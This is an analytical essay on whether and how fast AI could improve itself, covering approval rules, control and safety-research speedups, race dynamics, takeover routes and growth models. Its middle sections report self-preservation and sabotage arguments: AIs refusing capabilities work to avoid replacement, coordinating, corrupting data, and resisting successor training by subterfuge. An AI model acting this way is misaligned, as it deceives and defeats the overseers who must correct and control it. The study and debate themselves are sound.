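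Still, Shlegeris has a point that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Evidence from one capability level is of some use at the next, and more so when the levels are close together, so approvers can benefit by allowing only small steps. Carlsmith favours something like AI companies' safety policies, in which restraints continue to apply at each new level and developers have a realistic way to meet the standard for the next. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause during which researchers solve the problem permanently.

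### Approvers who cannot judge the stronger system

In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at a FAR.AI event that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet over two sessions. Their conditions ranged from fairly concrete ones, such as fixing weaknesses in computer security, to ones as broad as a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems with what is good for humanity. One condition, which Conitzer doesn't think was a joke, was that the AI should not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

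Conitzer believes the suggestions varied so much because people had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a much stronger version of present AI, which would hack systems and prove theorems but remain mostly in the digital world. Others imagined an AI that ran factories and built robots but still reasoned in ways people could follow. In a third scenario, the AI thinks in concepts people cannot grasp, and asking them to approve its plans would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. An approver who has only checked computer security has prepared only for the first outcome, and Conitzer knows of no good way to tell which one to expect.

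Human approval could also become a formality. Conitzer compares the approver to a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar kind of case, people will find it very hard to contradict a superhuman AI that argues that an even more capable one is safe.

Approvers can be partly competent to judge the next system, and the rule gives them ways to make better use of what they know. An approver who understood nothing about the system could only accept every application, which would make the rule worthless, or refuse every one, which would turn it into a ban. Partly competent approvers can insist on smaller steps, and they can require the developer to set out its reasons before training starts so that other experts can challenge them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests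 doing this through a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, at each stage of development. If the approvers remain unconvinced, they can refuse while the system they have to control is still the current, weaker one.

They might also ask trusted AIs to help. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes the conditions under which this could continue from one generation of AI to the next. The first AI would have to be aligned, wise and competent enough to make each successor more aligned, wise and competent than the last. But people would still have to judge whether the first AI meets those conditions, and everything afterwards depends on their judging correctly. Conitzer therefore regards fully automated alignment research as almost a contradiction in terms, since building the AI that does it would be the last alignment work people did. He thinks such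 research would be better than nothing if recursive self-improvement went ahead anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach.

Conitzer concludes that nobody can assert that recursive self-improvement is safe while people do not even understand its risks. He allows that it may fizzle out, and he does not claim that it will end in disaster. This lack of understanding is enough to justify refusing approval for now if the developer has to prove safety, but the developer could go ahead if the regulator had to prove danger.

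### How much a delay is worth

If an approver refuses a step up in capability for six months, the value of the delay depends on how much researchers learn in that time, and AI may do most of the research. Six months would equal five years of unaided work if AI makes safety research ten times as fast, but only nine months if AI makes it one and a half times as fast.

Greenblatt asks how this speed-up compares with the one for capability research. The comparison depends on how much AI labour it takes to raise capability from one level to the next, and how much it takes to make systems at the higher level safe, starting from safe systems at the lower level. If safety needs much more labour, it will fall behind whenever both kinds of research run at full speed, however many AIs work on safety.

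Greenblatt considers a company that spends 5 per cent of its resources on reducing takeover risk and has already built well-aligned AIs able to do all its safety work. He guesses that safety would be secure if more than 100,000 of these AIs could work for the equivalent of 20 years before capability rose by another three standard deviations. At 40 times human speed, the work would take half a year. He thinks there is about a 65 per cent chance that capability would rise that far within the half-year, before the work was finished.

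However, the AIs doing the safety work would also be improving. Greenblatt supposes that they become about three times as productive after a rise of one standard deviation and ten times as productive after two. From this he estimates that they could finish in about 0.05 years, or less than three weeks, and he puts the chance that safety keeps up at roughly 80 per cent. If the AIs spent a third of the period at their starting speed and a third at each of the two faster speeds, they would need nearly six weeks. The difference matters little, since Greenblatt considers the model crude.

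The 80 per cent figure also applies only if the company has aligned the first AIs. Greenblatt put the chance of failing before that point at about 25 per cent if the company divided its safety effort ideally, and about 70 per cent if it divided the effort as he expected. He later decided that one of the inputs to the higher figure was too pessimistic. The gap still suggests that a delay is worth much less if the company spends it on the wrong work.

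Safety research may gain less from AI than capability research does. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt explains that AI is well suited to capability research because progress is easy to measure and separate improvements usually add up. A researcher who wants a model to train twice as fast, for example, can tell when it is halfway there. Safety researchers who study whether an AI is secretly plotting have no such measure, because a plotting AI tries to avoid detection. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times as fast before safety research does, though the forecast is very uncertain and took about a week to prepare. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith takes some comfort that other kinds of research are hard to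 evaluate too, so companies will want to solve the problem, but he warns that the solution may come too late.

Others are more hopeful. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* predicts that AI that is still safe will make safety research three to five times as fast, and that a tenfold gain would need models not far beyond current ones. A commenter who debated the question with Greenblatt noted that many lines of safety research do not require a model that is actually plotting. For example, researchers can test their monitoring on a model deliberately trained to misbehave.

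Slower capability progress would not necessarily give safety researchers an advantage. If small experiments turn out to be a poor guide to large systems, both capability and safety research will slow. Greenblatt mostly accepts this point. An approval rule, by contrast, holds back only capability research. During a hold, a company that had been devoting 5 per cent of its AI labour to safety could devote nearly all of it, up to 20 times as much, though this would probably not produce 20 times the progress.

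If developers hold at an early level, their AIs are easier to control but less useful as researchers. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, recommends that a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months should normally stop once its AIs are capable enough to take over safety work. Stopping later would gain little, because people would have to check the AIs' research, and smarter AIs would have to wait for them to understand it. Greenblatt and Larsen would stop earlier if the company could not control AIs of that level or had an unusually large lead. They think a misaligned takeover is arguably the plan's most likely outcome.

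### Time for what?

The slower safety research is, the longer the hold has to last. Some people who are very pessimistic about this research therefore want to abandon technical work and campaign only for an international ban. Carlsmith reads Yudkowsky and Soares as close to this position, since they would use the time to make humans more intelligent and leave alignment to the enhanced researchers.

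Carlsmith disagrees because he doubts that a ban would last long enough to enhance human brains. He argues that this would probably take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the methods, people would have to acquire the enhancements, and those people would then have to do the research. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two similar reasons against a permanent pause: it would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and the longer it lasted, the more likely a covert project would be to succeed. If the time is limited, people need to have made useful progress by the time it ends. Carlsmith also sees realistic scenarios in which technical work helps even if nobody restrains AI at all.

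Carlsmith's argument depends on the claim that AI can do useful safety research. Someone confident that it cannot, and that humanity survives only if a ban lasts for decades, has good reason to devote all their effort to the ban, but Carlsmith argues that nobody should be that confident.

### Lost benefits

A delay also postpones whatever good a more capable AI could do. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by Bostrom that considers only people alive today. If a safe superintelligence could greatly extend their lives, people it could have saved die in every year of delay. Bostrom concludes that even a perfectly run slowdown should last at most a few years once developers have built the most advanced systems they can make safe. His conclusion holds even if the initial risk from superintelligence is 99 per cent, because the best length for a slowdown depends on how fast the risk falls.

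Carlsmith accepts the reasoning but uses different figures. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. For civilisation as a whole, he assumes catastrophes unrelated to AI carry an existential risk of about 0.1 per cent a year. Another year of delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count.

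Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls to 15, 12, 11 and then 10.8 per cent over four years of delay. The third year removes 1 point, more than the 0.75 per cent of people who die that year. The fourth removes only 0.2 points, so it is worthwhile for civilisation as a whole but not for people alive today. Bostrom puts the yearly death rate at 2.5 per cent, at which the delay should end after two years, but Carlsmith considers that rate too high. Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations and expects a delay of at least a few years to be justified.

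So the objection limits how long approvers should keep refusing, but it does not defeat premise 5. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would keep restraining AI when the remaining risk was 1 per cent or less, or who demand something like a formal proof of safety. An approver has to ask what the next year of waiting would achieve. The answer could also change if the world became more dangerous in the meantime, for instance because existing AI made biological weapons easier to build.

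People keep the systems that approvers have already accepted, so they lose less than it may seem. Developers could also build narrow tools that do not act on their own, although Carlsmith suspects these tools would provide less of what people want from advanced AI than supporters hope.

### Who holds the power to approve

Carlsmith thinks that, within one country, the government could separate the power to approve AI from the power to use it. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers still compete. An AI regulator could likewise read each company's safety case without revealing trade secrets to rivals or running a powerful AI of its own.

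The regulator would still have considerable power. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) argues that even independent private verifiers would need licences, access to companies' systems, and authority to demand information and revoke certificates. The state would still oversee AI companies, but through new intermediaries. The article adds that if legal categories do not match what AI can do, audits based on them may only move the problem elsewhere. An approved capability level has the same weakness if nobody can measure capability well enough to tell when a system has exceeded it.

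Carlsmith finds it much harder to separate regulators from AI developers when rival countries are involved. Suppose the United States submitted a safety case to an international body with Chinese staff. American officials would assume that the technical details would reach China at once. If China had a secret project, those details would speed it up and shorten the time any limit could hold. The countries could share everything openly, but the leading country would then give up its advantage in algorithms. They could also merge their work into one project, or let one dominant country impose limits on everyone else. In either case, whoever decided what AI was allowed to do would also control the most powerful AI.

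This concentration of power is among Carlsmith's main worries about restraint. Another is that democratic countries could lose their lead to authoritarian ones, a risk he thinks safety advocates have been too unwilling to admit. He also finds the surveillance needed to stop all secret work on algorithms much more frightening than controls on chips. But an unrestrained race could also leave one company or government with overwhelming power, and a delay might give people time to prepare for that.

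Designers of an approval system can reduce the danger but not remove it. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposal to let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, and to publish the research done at the largest training centres. Publication would address the fear of leaks because little would remain secret, but the leading country would have to agree to it.

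### If a rival goes ahead

People often describe this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. Conitzer tests this description with a simple two-player game. Each player gains 1 by starting recursive self-improvement, and each process that starts causes expected damage r to both players.

If the damage adds up, a player who starts gains 1 and loses r, whatever the other player does, so starting is the better choice whenever r is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is negative when r is above one half. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between one half and 1. When r is above 1, even a purely selfish player does better by not starting.

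The result changes if the two risks are a single shared risk, meaning that either all such processes end in disaster or none do. Once one player has started, the other can start without adding to the danger. When r is above 1, each player then does best by copying the other, so either both hold back or both go ahead. Conitzer compares the players to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is lighting candles, the other might as well enjoy some too, though both would be better off if neither lit any.

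Carlsmith reaches a similar result. In his example, a country might expect a 50 per cent risk of extinction if it built superintelligence alone, 60 per cent if its rival did, and 10 per cent if neither rushed. The country has a reason to race if its rival is racing, but if the rival is holding back, racing adds 40 points of risk. Each country therefore mainly needs assurance that the other is holding back, which inspectors might provide. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each would gain by cheating even with that assurance, so an agreement would also need penalties.

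Neither game helps if the players disagree about r. A government that estimates r at one quarter expects to gain by starting and expects both sides to do better if both start, so it would have no reason to want an approval rule.

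## The case that rapid self-improvement is not the main danger

A government might put the expected damage at one quarter or lower because it doubts that a bootstrap-capable system would ever jump to overwhelming capability. The AI might decline to improve itself, or it might become far more intelligent than people but still need years to turn that intelligence into power. Or many AIs might gain power so gradually that no single system ever makes a jump. Someone who holds all three views can still expect an AI takeover by a different route.

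### Why an AI might decline

Most accounts of takeover assume that an AI would improve itself as soon as it could, because greater capability helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. He starts from the usual case for fearing misaligned AI, which is that a capable system may have any aims, that most aims would give it reason to seek power (instrumental convergence), and that alignment is hard. These points apply whoever builds the system, so if a much smarter AI would threaten the people who made it, it would also threaten a weaker AI that made it. When Salib writes that an AI "fears" something, he means only that it would act as if it did.

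His example is an AI that makes paper clips, AI1, which considers building a more capable successor, AI2. If AI1 gives AI2 a different goal, such as collecting steel, AI2 may take apart the machines that AI1 runs on. Giving AI2 the same goal may not help. Developers usually reward an AI for what it does itself, so AI1's goal may be to maximise the paper clips that AI1 makes. If AI2's goal is likewise to maximise the paper clips that AI2 makes, the two compete for metal, and AI2 is better at getting it.

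AI1 could instead train AI2 on a shared reward, so that the same results count as success for both. But an AI may not end up pursuing what its trainers rewarded, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. In an experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, and the AI learned to collect all of them. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered every key before opening the last chest. In the same way, AI1 may have learned to value bending metal into paper clips, while AI2 discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. AI2 then makes more paper clips but, by AI1's standards, wastes the metal. AI1 can't simply copy its real aims into AI2, because they are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

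Whether an AI acts on this danger depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own aims. If it can improve itself before it recognises the danger, it will start improving itself and stop partway, when it sees the danger. If it learns to align successors first, it has no reason to stop. Salib thinks recognition will probably come first and alignment last, because recognition is the easiest and alignment the hardest. Most people can follow the argument that a smarter machine might have different aims, but only a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He found a similar pattern in GPT-4, which could explain the danger but did not seem very good at AI research.

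Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have a chance to solve alignment before the AIs did. If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, AIs could improve without a pause, but he argues that people would probably soon solve such an easy problem too.

A single AI's refusal to self-improve would achieve little if others went ahead. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate more easily than governments do, because there would be few of them at first, they could show one another their code, and exact copies could predict one another's choices. They might also sabotage human research, by corrupting data or adding bugs, to stop people from building something more capable.

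The argument means we can't assume that System B, which could train a winning successor in three months without being noticed, would start as soon as it could. But the pause is safe only while nobody has solved AI1's version of the problem, which is how an AI can align its successors with itself. A misaligned AI that solved it would have no reason to wait any longer, and the solution would not align that AI with people.

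### Why it might go ahead anyway

Salib's argument is strongest when an AI trains a successor from scratch or retrains one thoroughly, but an AI could choose smaller changes. *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* ("foom" is slang for an intelligence explosion) points out that an AI could experiment on copies of itself and inspect itself more closely than people can. It could alter one copy, test it in isolation and delete it if its aims had shifted. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AIs might begin with a slightly more capable successor that they could still trust.

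An altered AI might not want its old aims back. This matters less if the unaltered original runs the tests and controls the computers, though the original would still have to notice the change. Salib also regards faster hardware as a limited and fairly low-risk improvement, but he warns that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities, and that an AI might have to build a chip factory, which people could discover. An AI that only wanted more of the chips people already make would not need to build a factory.

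A small chance of error at each step can add up over many steps. Suppose each new version of an AI has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the aims of the one before. The original aims then have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving 50 versions, or about 95 per cent if the chance per version is 99.9 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a cautious AI would need either very good tests or few versions to reach the capability it wanted. Caution also takes time, so a less careful AI might reach that capability first.

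An AI would also have to consider what happens if it waits. If it expects to pursue its aims undisturbed for years, it has little reason to build a successor with only a 30 per cent chance of sharing them. But companies retire their models. David Manheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, an essay partly addressed to future AIs, argues that a model should refuse to help build its successor because doing so only hastens its own replacement. An AI that expects its developer to replace it whatever it does, however, has a reason to take the risk. If waiting leaves it a 5 per cent chance of seeing its aims fulfilled, building a successor with a 30 per cent chance of sharing them is the better option.

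Competition adds to the pressure, since an AI may reason, as many developers do, that if it refuses, another company's AI will go ahead. A defender of the essay replied that people race partly because they are unsure the danger is real, and that more capable AIs would be less unsure. Instead of taking the risk, such an AI could also try to persuade people to slow down, or help them in the hope that they would agree to keep it running.

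There is little direct evidence about which way an AI would decide. One commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* described a tabletop exercise in which the AIs, all misaligned, refused to start an intelligence explosion because they did not expect to control the resulting superintelligences. In another exercise, an American AI would not work on capabilities until its company put people it trusted in charge, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress. People played the AIs, so the exercises show only that the argument can persuade people who imagine themselves in an AI's position. The question could also be tested on real systems. *Agents don't have to be aligned to help us* predicts that an upcoming version of Anthropic's model Claude will at least sometimes try to prevent the training of its successor, by persuasion or subterfuge.

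People may order an AI to keep improving itself even if it would choose to stop. Salib acknowledges that people could waste the pause by raising AI to superhuman levels themselves. Manheim accepts that companies can punish refusals or keep retraining a model until it complies. Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells a takeover story in which a company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they write that Galvanic could plausibly have just told Sable to improve itself as much as possible.

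Real companies intend to do something close to this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a more than 60 per cent chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Clark also reprints a statement that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Its signatories, who include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, ask the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development.

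Salib's argument is therefore more reassuring about secret projects than about official ones. A misaligned System B might have good reason not to begin its three-month project, but a company that ordered it to train a successor would still get one unless System B refused or sabotaged the work. An open refusal would at least warn the company that the model had aims of its own. Hidden sabotage would also slow progress, but people might mistake it for ordinary failure.

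### Research, weapons and supply chains

Even if System B does go ahead and becomes far more intelligent than any person, it might not be overwhelmingly capable. A critic on a forum for effective altruists examined takeover scenarios by Cotra, Yudkowsky and the AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky, and found too little in them about how an AI would get from intelligence to power.

The critic first disputed that more researchers, or cleverer ones, produce proportionally faster science. The number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about 70 years, but it isn't clear that science has sped up. Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that progress depends on the right ideas and instruments being available. An AI can play Go against itself millions of times, but it cannot "research against itself", because someone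 has to collect data from the world.

Weapons take even longer. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins, which form a tiny factory that makes microscopic machines. The critic replied that nobody knows how to design such a factory, and that learning how would take years of experiments. An AI that wanted to kill people with an artificial bacterium might not care about safety, but it would still have to test the bacterium to be confident it worked.

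If a project needs four years of thinking and six years of building and testing, AI that does the thinking a hundred times faster only shortens it to slightly more than six years. If better planning also halves the physical work, the project takes about three years. At the 1 per cent daily chance of discovery from the earlier example, a secret three-year project would almost never succeed. If the critic is right, a system could complete an intelligence explosion in a few months and still be years away from overwhelming capability, even with no shortage of computing power.

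A commenter replied that historical timetables show only how long people took, and that a very intelligent AI could choose its experiments better and learn more from each one. The commenter added that the AI could consider many technologies, such as fusion, bioengineering and tiny factories, and would need only one in which intelligence could replace most of the trial and error. The commenter expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of microscopic robots to take between a day and five years, and guessed that the critic would say three to ten years. The ranges overlap, and nobody has evidence that would narrow either much.

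A better answer is that an AI may not have to build an industry in secret, because people may build it themselves and invite AI to run it. If robots are profitable, companies will order robot factories whether or not an AI has plans for them, and the years of construction will not arouse suspicion. An AI could also rely on existing infrastructure, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, and the F-35's timetable is weak evidence of how long a plan would take if it needs no new aircraft.

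The critic's third point was that an AI would struggle to recruit people. Successful leaders have relied on personal presence, and an AI that worked through a human front man would depend on him. Governments could also freeze its money. The critic doubted that an AI would learn social skills, which now looks mistaken. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and by September 2025 ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users. But being able to persuade someone in conversation does not necessarily mean being able to win the loyalty of an army.

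These physical limits offer the most protection when people already distrust the AI and can refuse it factories and materials, and much less when people trust it and give it what it needs. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Faster thinking alone does not settle this, because much depends on what people have already connected to AI by the time it tries.

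### Many AIs and no decisive jump

The third view is that developers may get more than one attempt. *More Was Possible*, Collier's 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls the intelligence explosion probably the most controversial premise among people who worry seriously about superintelligence. Collier says most safety researchers are much less convinced than Yudkowsky and Soares that a single AI will rapidly become able to defeat everyone. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario Collier considers relatively extreme, has several competing AIs that become more capable and more power-seeking over a period of years. Collier argues that if progress is continuous, developers get more than one chance, because what they learn from today's systems still applies to the next ones.

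One participant in the debate over the review compared AI to genetically engineered people. If the technology kept improving, such people would eventually surpass everyone else. They would gradually take senior jobs and accumulate wealth, but nobody could name the day someone created "the superhuman". AI companies might likewise release imperfect systems, see how they fail and correct the next version, as they have done before. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in a persona called Sydney, wrote jealous messages after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier notes that such open hostility is now extremely rare.

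The writer Max Harms replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that continuous progress need not be slow. *AI 2027*, for example, extends existing trends and still reaches an intelligence explosion. Like Yudkowsky, Harms thinks people would get only one attempt at aligning an AI strong enough to take over, no matter how much they had learned from weaker ones.

Harms assumes that people will eventually face an AI, or a group of AIs, that they could not contain if it were misaligned. Gradualists argue that this may never happen. If older AIs and human institutions can always contain the newest system, a misaligned system is a setback, and developers can try again. This depends largely on whether the older AIs stay aligned.

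Rapid self-improvement is less central to Yudkowsky and Soares's case than Collier suggests. Harms says they deliberately wrote their takeover story about AIs that cannot improve themselves much until after humanity has lost power. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they write that their argument does not require a sudden gap between one generation of machines and the next, although their best guess is that one will occur. Many companies might instead improve their AIs in lockstep. Their book also mentions thousands of superhuman AIs that wait for a day when acting together would succeed.

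If power spreads gradually across many AIs, a system like System B is less dangerous. No single AI would be far enough ahead to take over, and rivals could use their own capable AIs to resist one that tried.

People could still lose control to all the AIs together. If 20 AI systems each ran a twentieth of a country's banking, electricity and freight, people could shut any one of them down in an afternoon, because the other 19 could cover for it. But shutting down all 20 would cut power to hospitals and leave shops without food. An approver who examines the systems one at a time may correctly find that none could take over by itself, and so miss this risk.

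The AIs might use this position deliberately. They could act together if they had the same hidden aims or could bargain with one another. Salib argues that AIs could cooperate to refuse self-improvement because they could show one another their code and predict what their copies would do. Those abilities would be just as useful for planning a takeover.

People could also lose control without any AI planning a takeover, and Manheim points out that no particular system has to gain control. Companies in hard competition may hand AI one decision after another because any company that refuses falls behind. The result could be what Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment rather than a takeover, but it would be just as hard to reverse.

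Gradual change gives people time, but it can also make stopping more costly. A commenter on the debate observed that stock markets depend on AI investment much more than they did five years ago, and that people already use this as an argument against a ban. If the dependence keeps growing, people may find it harder to act each year, even as they understand the danger better. An approval rule for this kind of danger would have to cover both the capability of each system and how much of a society's work AI does in total.

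Collier is right that these details affect policy. People who expect a single AI to leap ahead have good reason to want strict limits on the chips it could use, while those who expect a gradual transfer of control have more reason to want competing AIs that monitor one another and ways to keep essential services running without AI.

### No sign of autonomous self-improvement in 2025

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues from the historical record against expecting an intelligence explosion soon. El Louadi found no instance of sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since Good described such an explosion. Experiments had produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles. Human researchers had conceived every major advance in model design from 2023 to 2025, and they still chose the goals, data and search methods.

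El Louadi also argues that if AI were speeding up its own development, each advance should become cheaper. Instead, annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion over the period he studied, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He regards rapid self-improvement as speculative and wants governments to focus on harms they can already observe, such as job losses and the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

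The MMLU comparison is weak because the test has a maximum score of 100. A model that already answers nearly 90 per cent of the questions correctly cannot gain another 16 points, however much it improves at other things. Rising spending doesn't show that AI contributes nothing, because a company may spend more when each researcher achieves more. And the 60-year record is weak evidence of what happens once machines can do AI research, because for nearly all of that time no machine could.

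Two of El Louadi's claims are now out of date. He called current models "narrow", but the AI in Conitzer's 2026 test was a general-purpose system that could train a language model by itself. He also treated AI progress as the work of human researchers alone, but by May 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic saw early signs that AI was helping to speed up AI research and development.

El Louadi's central finding is harder to dismiss because Anthropic reported in 2026 that its systems could not yet develop their successors alone. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a prediction that Claude "will be able to" find ways to get more from the same computing power entirely by itself, but for now people remain part of the process, as they do with System C.

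## How long an AI would need to become overwhelmingly capable

If AI systems could develop their successors without people, the time they would need to become overwhelmingly capable would depend on how much each improvement helped with the next and how long each one took. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't specify either. A simple growth model can't determine them, but it shows why estimates range from months to decades.

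### A model of the feedback

Let A be AI's ability to do AI research, on a scale where A = 1 at the start. The model is

dA/dt = gA^p.

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and g is the initial growth rate. The exponent p is the strength of the feedback, or how much a better AI researcher speeds up further improvement. When A doubles, it then rises 1.4 times as fast if p is 0.5, twice as fast if p is 1, and 2.8 times as fast if p is 1.5.

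Growth relative to size is gA^(p − 1). If p is below 1, this falls as A rises. A better AI still makes larger improvements, but they are smaller as a percentage of what it can already do, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is exactly 1, the percentage stays the same and growth is exponential, with every doubling taking equally long. If p is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... adds up to 1, and A reaches infinity after 1/(g(p − 1)) years. Hardly anyone expects real AI to do this, and the model must stop fitting reality at some earlier point.

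Solving the equation shows that reaching level A takes (A^(1 − p) − 1)/(g(1 − p)) years, or ln(A)/g years if p is 1. The times below use g = 2 per year.

| Rise in A | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2.2 years | 1.2 years | 8.2 months |
| Hundredfold | 9 years | 2.3 years | 10.8 months |
| Thousandfold | about 31 years | 3.5 years | 11.6 months |

These figures are illustrative. Nobody knows what rise in research ability would make takeover possible, and A does not directly measure hacking, persuasion or weapons design. But the table shows that the strength of the feedback matters more when a larger rise is needed. The slowest case would take about three times as long as the fastest to reach a tenfold rise, and more than 30 times as long to reach a thousandfold rise.

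System B, the earlier example of a bootstrap-capable system, needed only three months. A thousandfold rise in that time would require g to be about 8 per year at p = 1.5, 28 at p = 1 and 245 at p = 0.5. Bootstrapping in three months therefore requires either a much faster start than the one in the table or a much smaller rise.

People would also learn little from early progress about which case they were in. After three months, A would be 1.56 at p = 0.5, 1.65 at p = 1 and 1.78 at p = 1.5, and no existing test of research ability could reliably distinguish these values. At p = 1.5, A would reach 4 after six months, 16 after nine and 144 after eleven, then pass 1,000 less than three weeks later. An approver who waited for clear evidence of strong feedback might have only weeks left to act.

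### What the strength of the feedback depends on

Ord (2026), who works on AI governance at Oxford University, explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how recent models derive p from the economics of research. The models start from two reasons why adding researchers brings less progress than one might hope. First, researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The parameter λ, which is at most 1, describes how much of the gain remains. Second, ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, and β describes how quickly this happens.

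Now suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that A measures how efficiently they use those chips. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. The exponent then comes out as

p = 1 + λ − β,

so growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.3, p is 1.5. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.9, p is 0.5. Two people who disagree this much about duplication and the supply of ideas will disagree about whether a thousandfold rise takes a year or a generation. Neither can point to a measurement, because no AI company has yet automated all its research.

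Ord adds that this is really a model of a labour explosion, in which the number of AI researchers grows but their quality stays the same. In practice they would also work on making themselves smarter, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

### Improvement in rounds

In the equation, improvement is continuous, but AI improves in rounds. An AI helps design a new training method, a company uses the method to train a new model, and only then can the new model help design the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that researchers have neglected it.

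He proves that when A grows in rounds, it can reach infinity in a finite time only if two conditions hold. The rounds must shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and A must rise without limit over those rounds. If every round lasted at least a day, A would stay finite on any given date even if each round multiplied it by a million. Adding the same small amount each round would be sufficient if the rounds shortened quickly enough.

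Ord illustrates this with a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AIs do research to make computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

A minimum length for each round can increase the total time needed. Suppose every round doubles A, so ten rounds increase it slightly more than a thousandfold. If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the ten rounds take just under a year. If no round can be shorter than a month, they take 17 and a half months. If every round takes six months, they take five years.

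Ord distinguishes several kinds of growth, with different conditions in the continuous model and in rounds.

| Kind of growth | If improvement is continuous | If improvement comes in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential | The rate of improvement rises more slowly than A (p below 1) | With rounds of equal length, each adds a smaller percentage than the last |
| Exponential | The rate rises in proportion to A (p = 1) | Rounds of equal length each multiply A by the same factor |
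| Faster than exponential, but never infinite | A narrow range of cases, such as a rate proportional to A log A | The gain per round rises faster than A, while rounds cannot shrink below some minimum |
| Infinite in finite time | Any p above 1, and a few slightly weaker cases | Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and A rises without limit |

If AI improves in rounds, Ord considers growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite to be the default form of explosive growth, because he finds it very unlikely that anyone could bring the time between generations close to zero. In continuous models, this kind of growth looks like a mathematical curiosity. Rising growth rates are therefore not a sign that a singularity is coming. If some measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and this pattern continued, the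 measure would never reach infinity.

He sketches how an explosion might unfold. At first AI grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it later levels off as A approaches some ceiling.

A ceiling on an AI's capabilities could be at any level. Ord mentions limits to intelligence itself, to what silicon chips or neural networks can do, and to what an AI can learn from the available training data. He also says a particular AI might stall well before any of these. If the ceiling is below the level needed for takeover, the system is not bootstrap-capable, however fast it grows at first.

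The process could be dangerous even without a singularity, because the length of the bootstrapping time matters more to anyone trying to intervene than whether the curve has a singularity. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year. The thousandfold rise in the p = 1 example would then take about four months instead of 3.5 years. That is much less than the 11.6 months A would take, in theory, to become infinite at p = 1.5.

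### Chips and experiments

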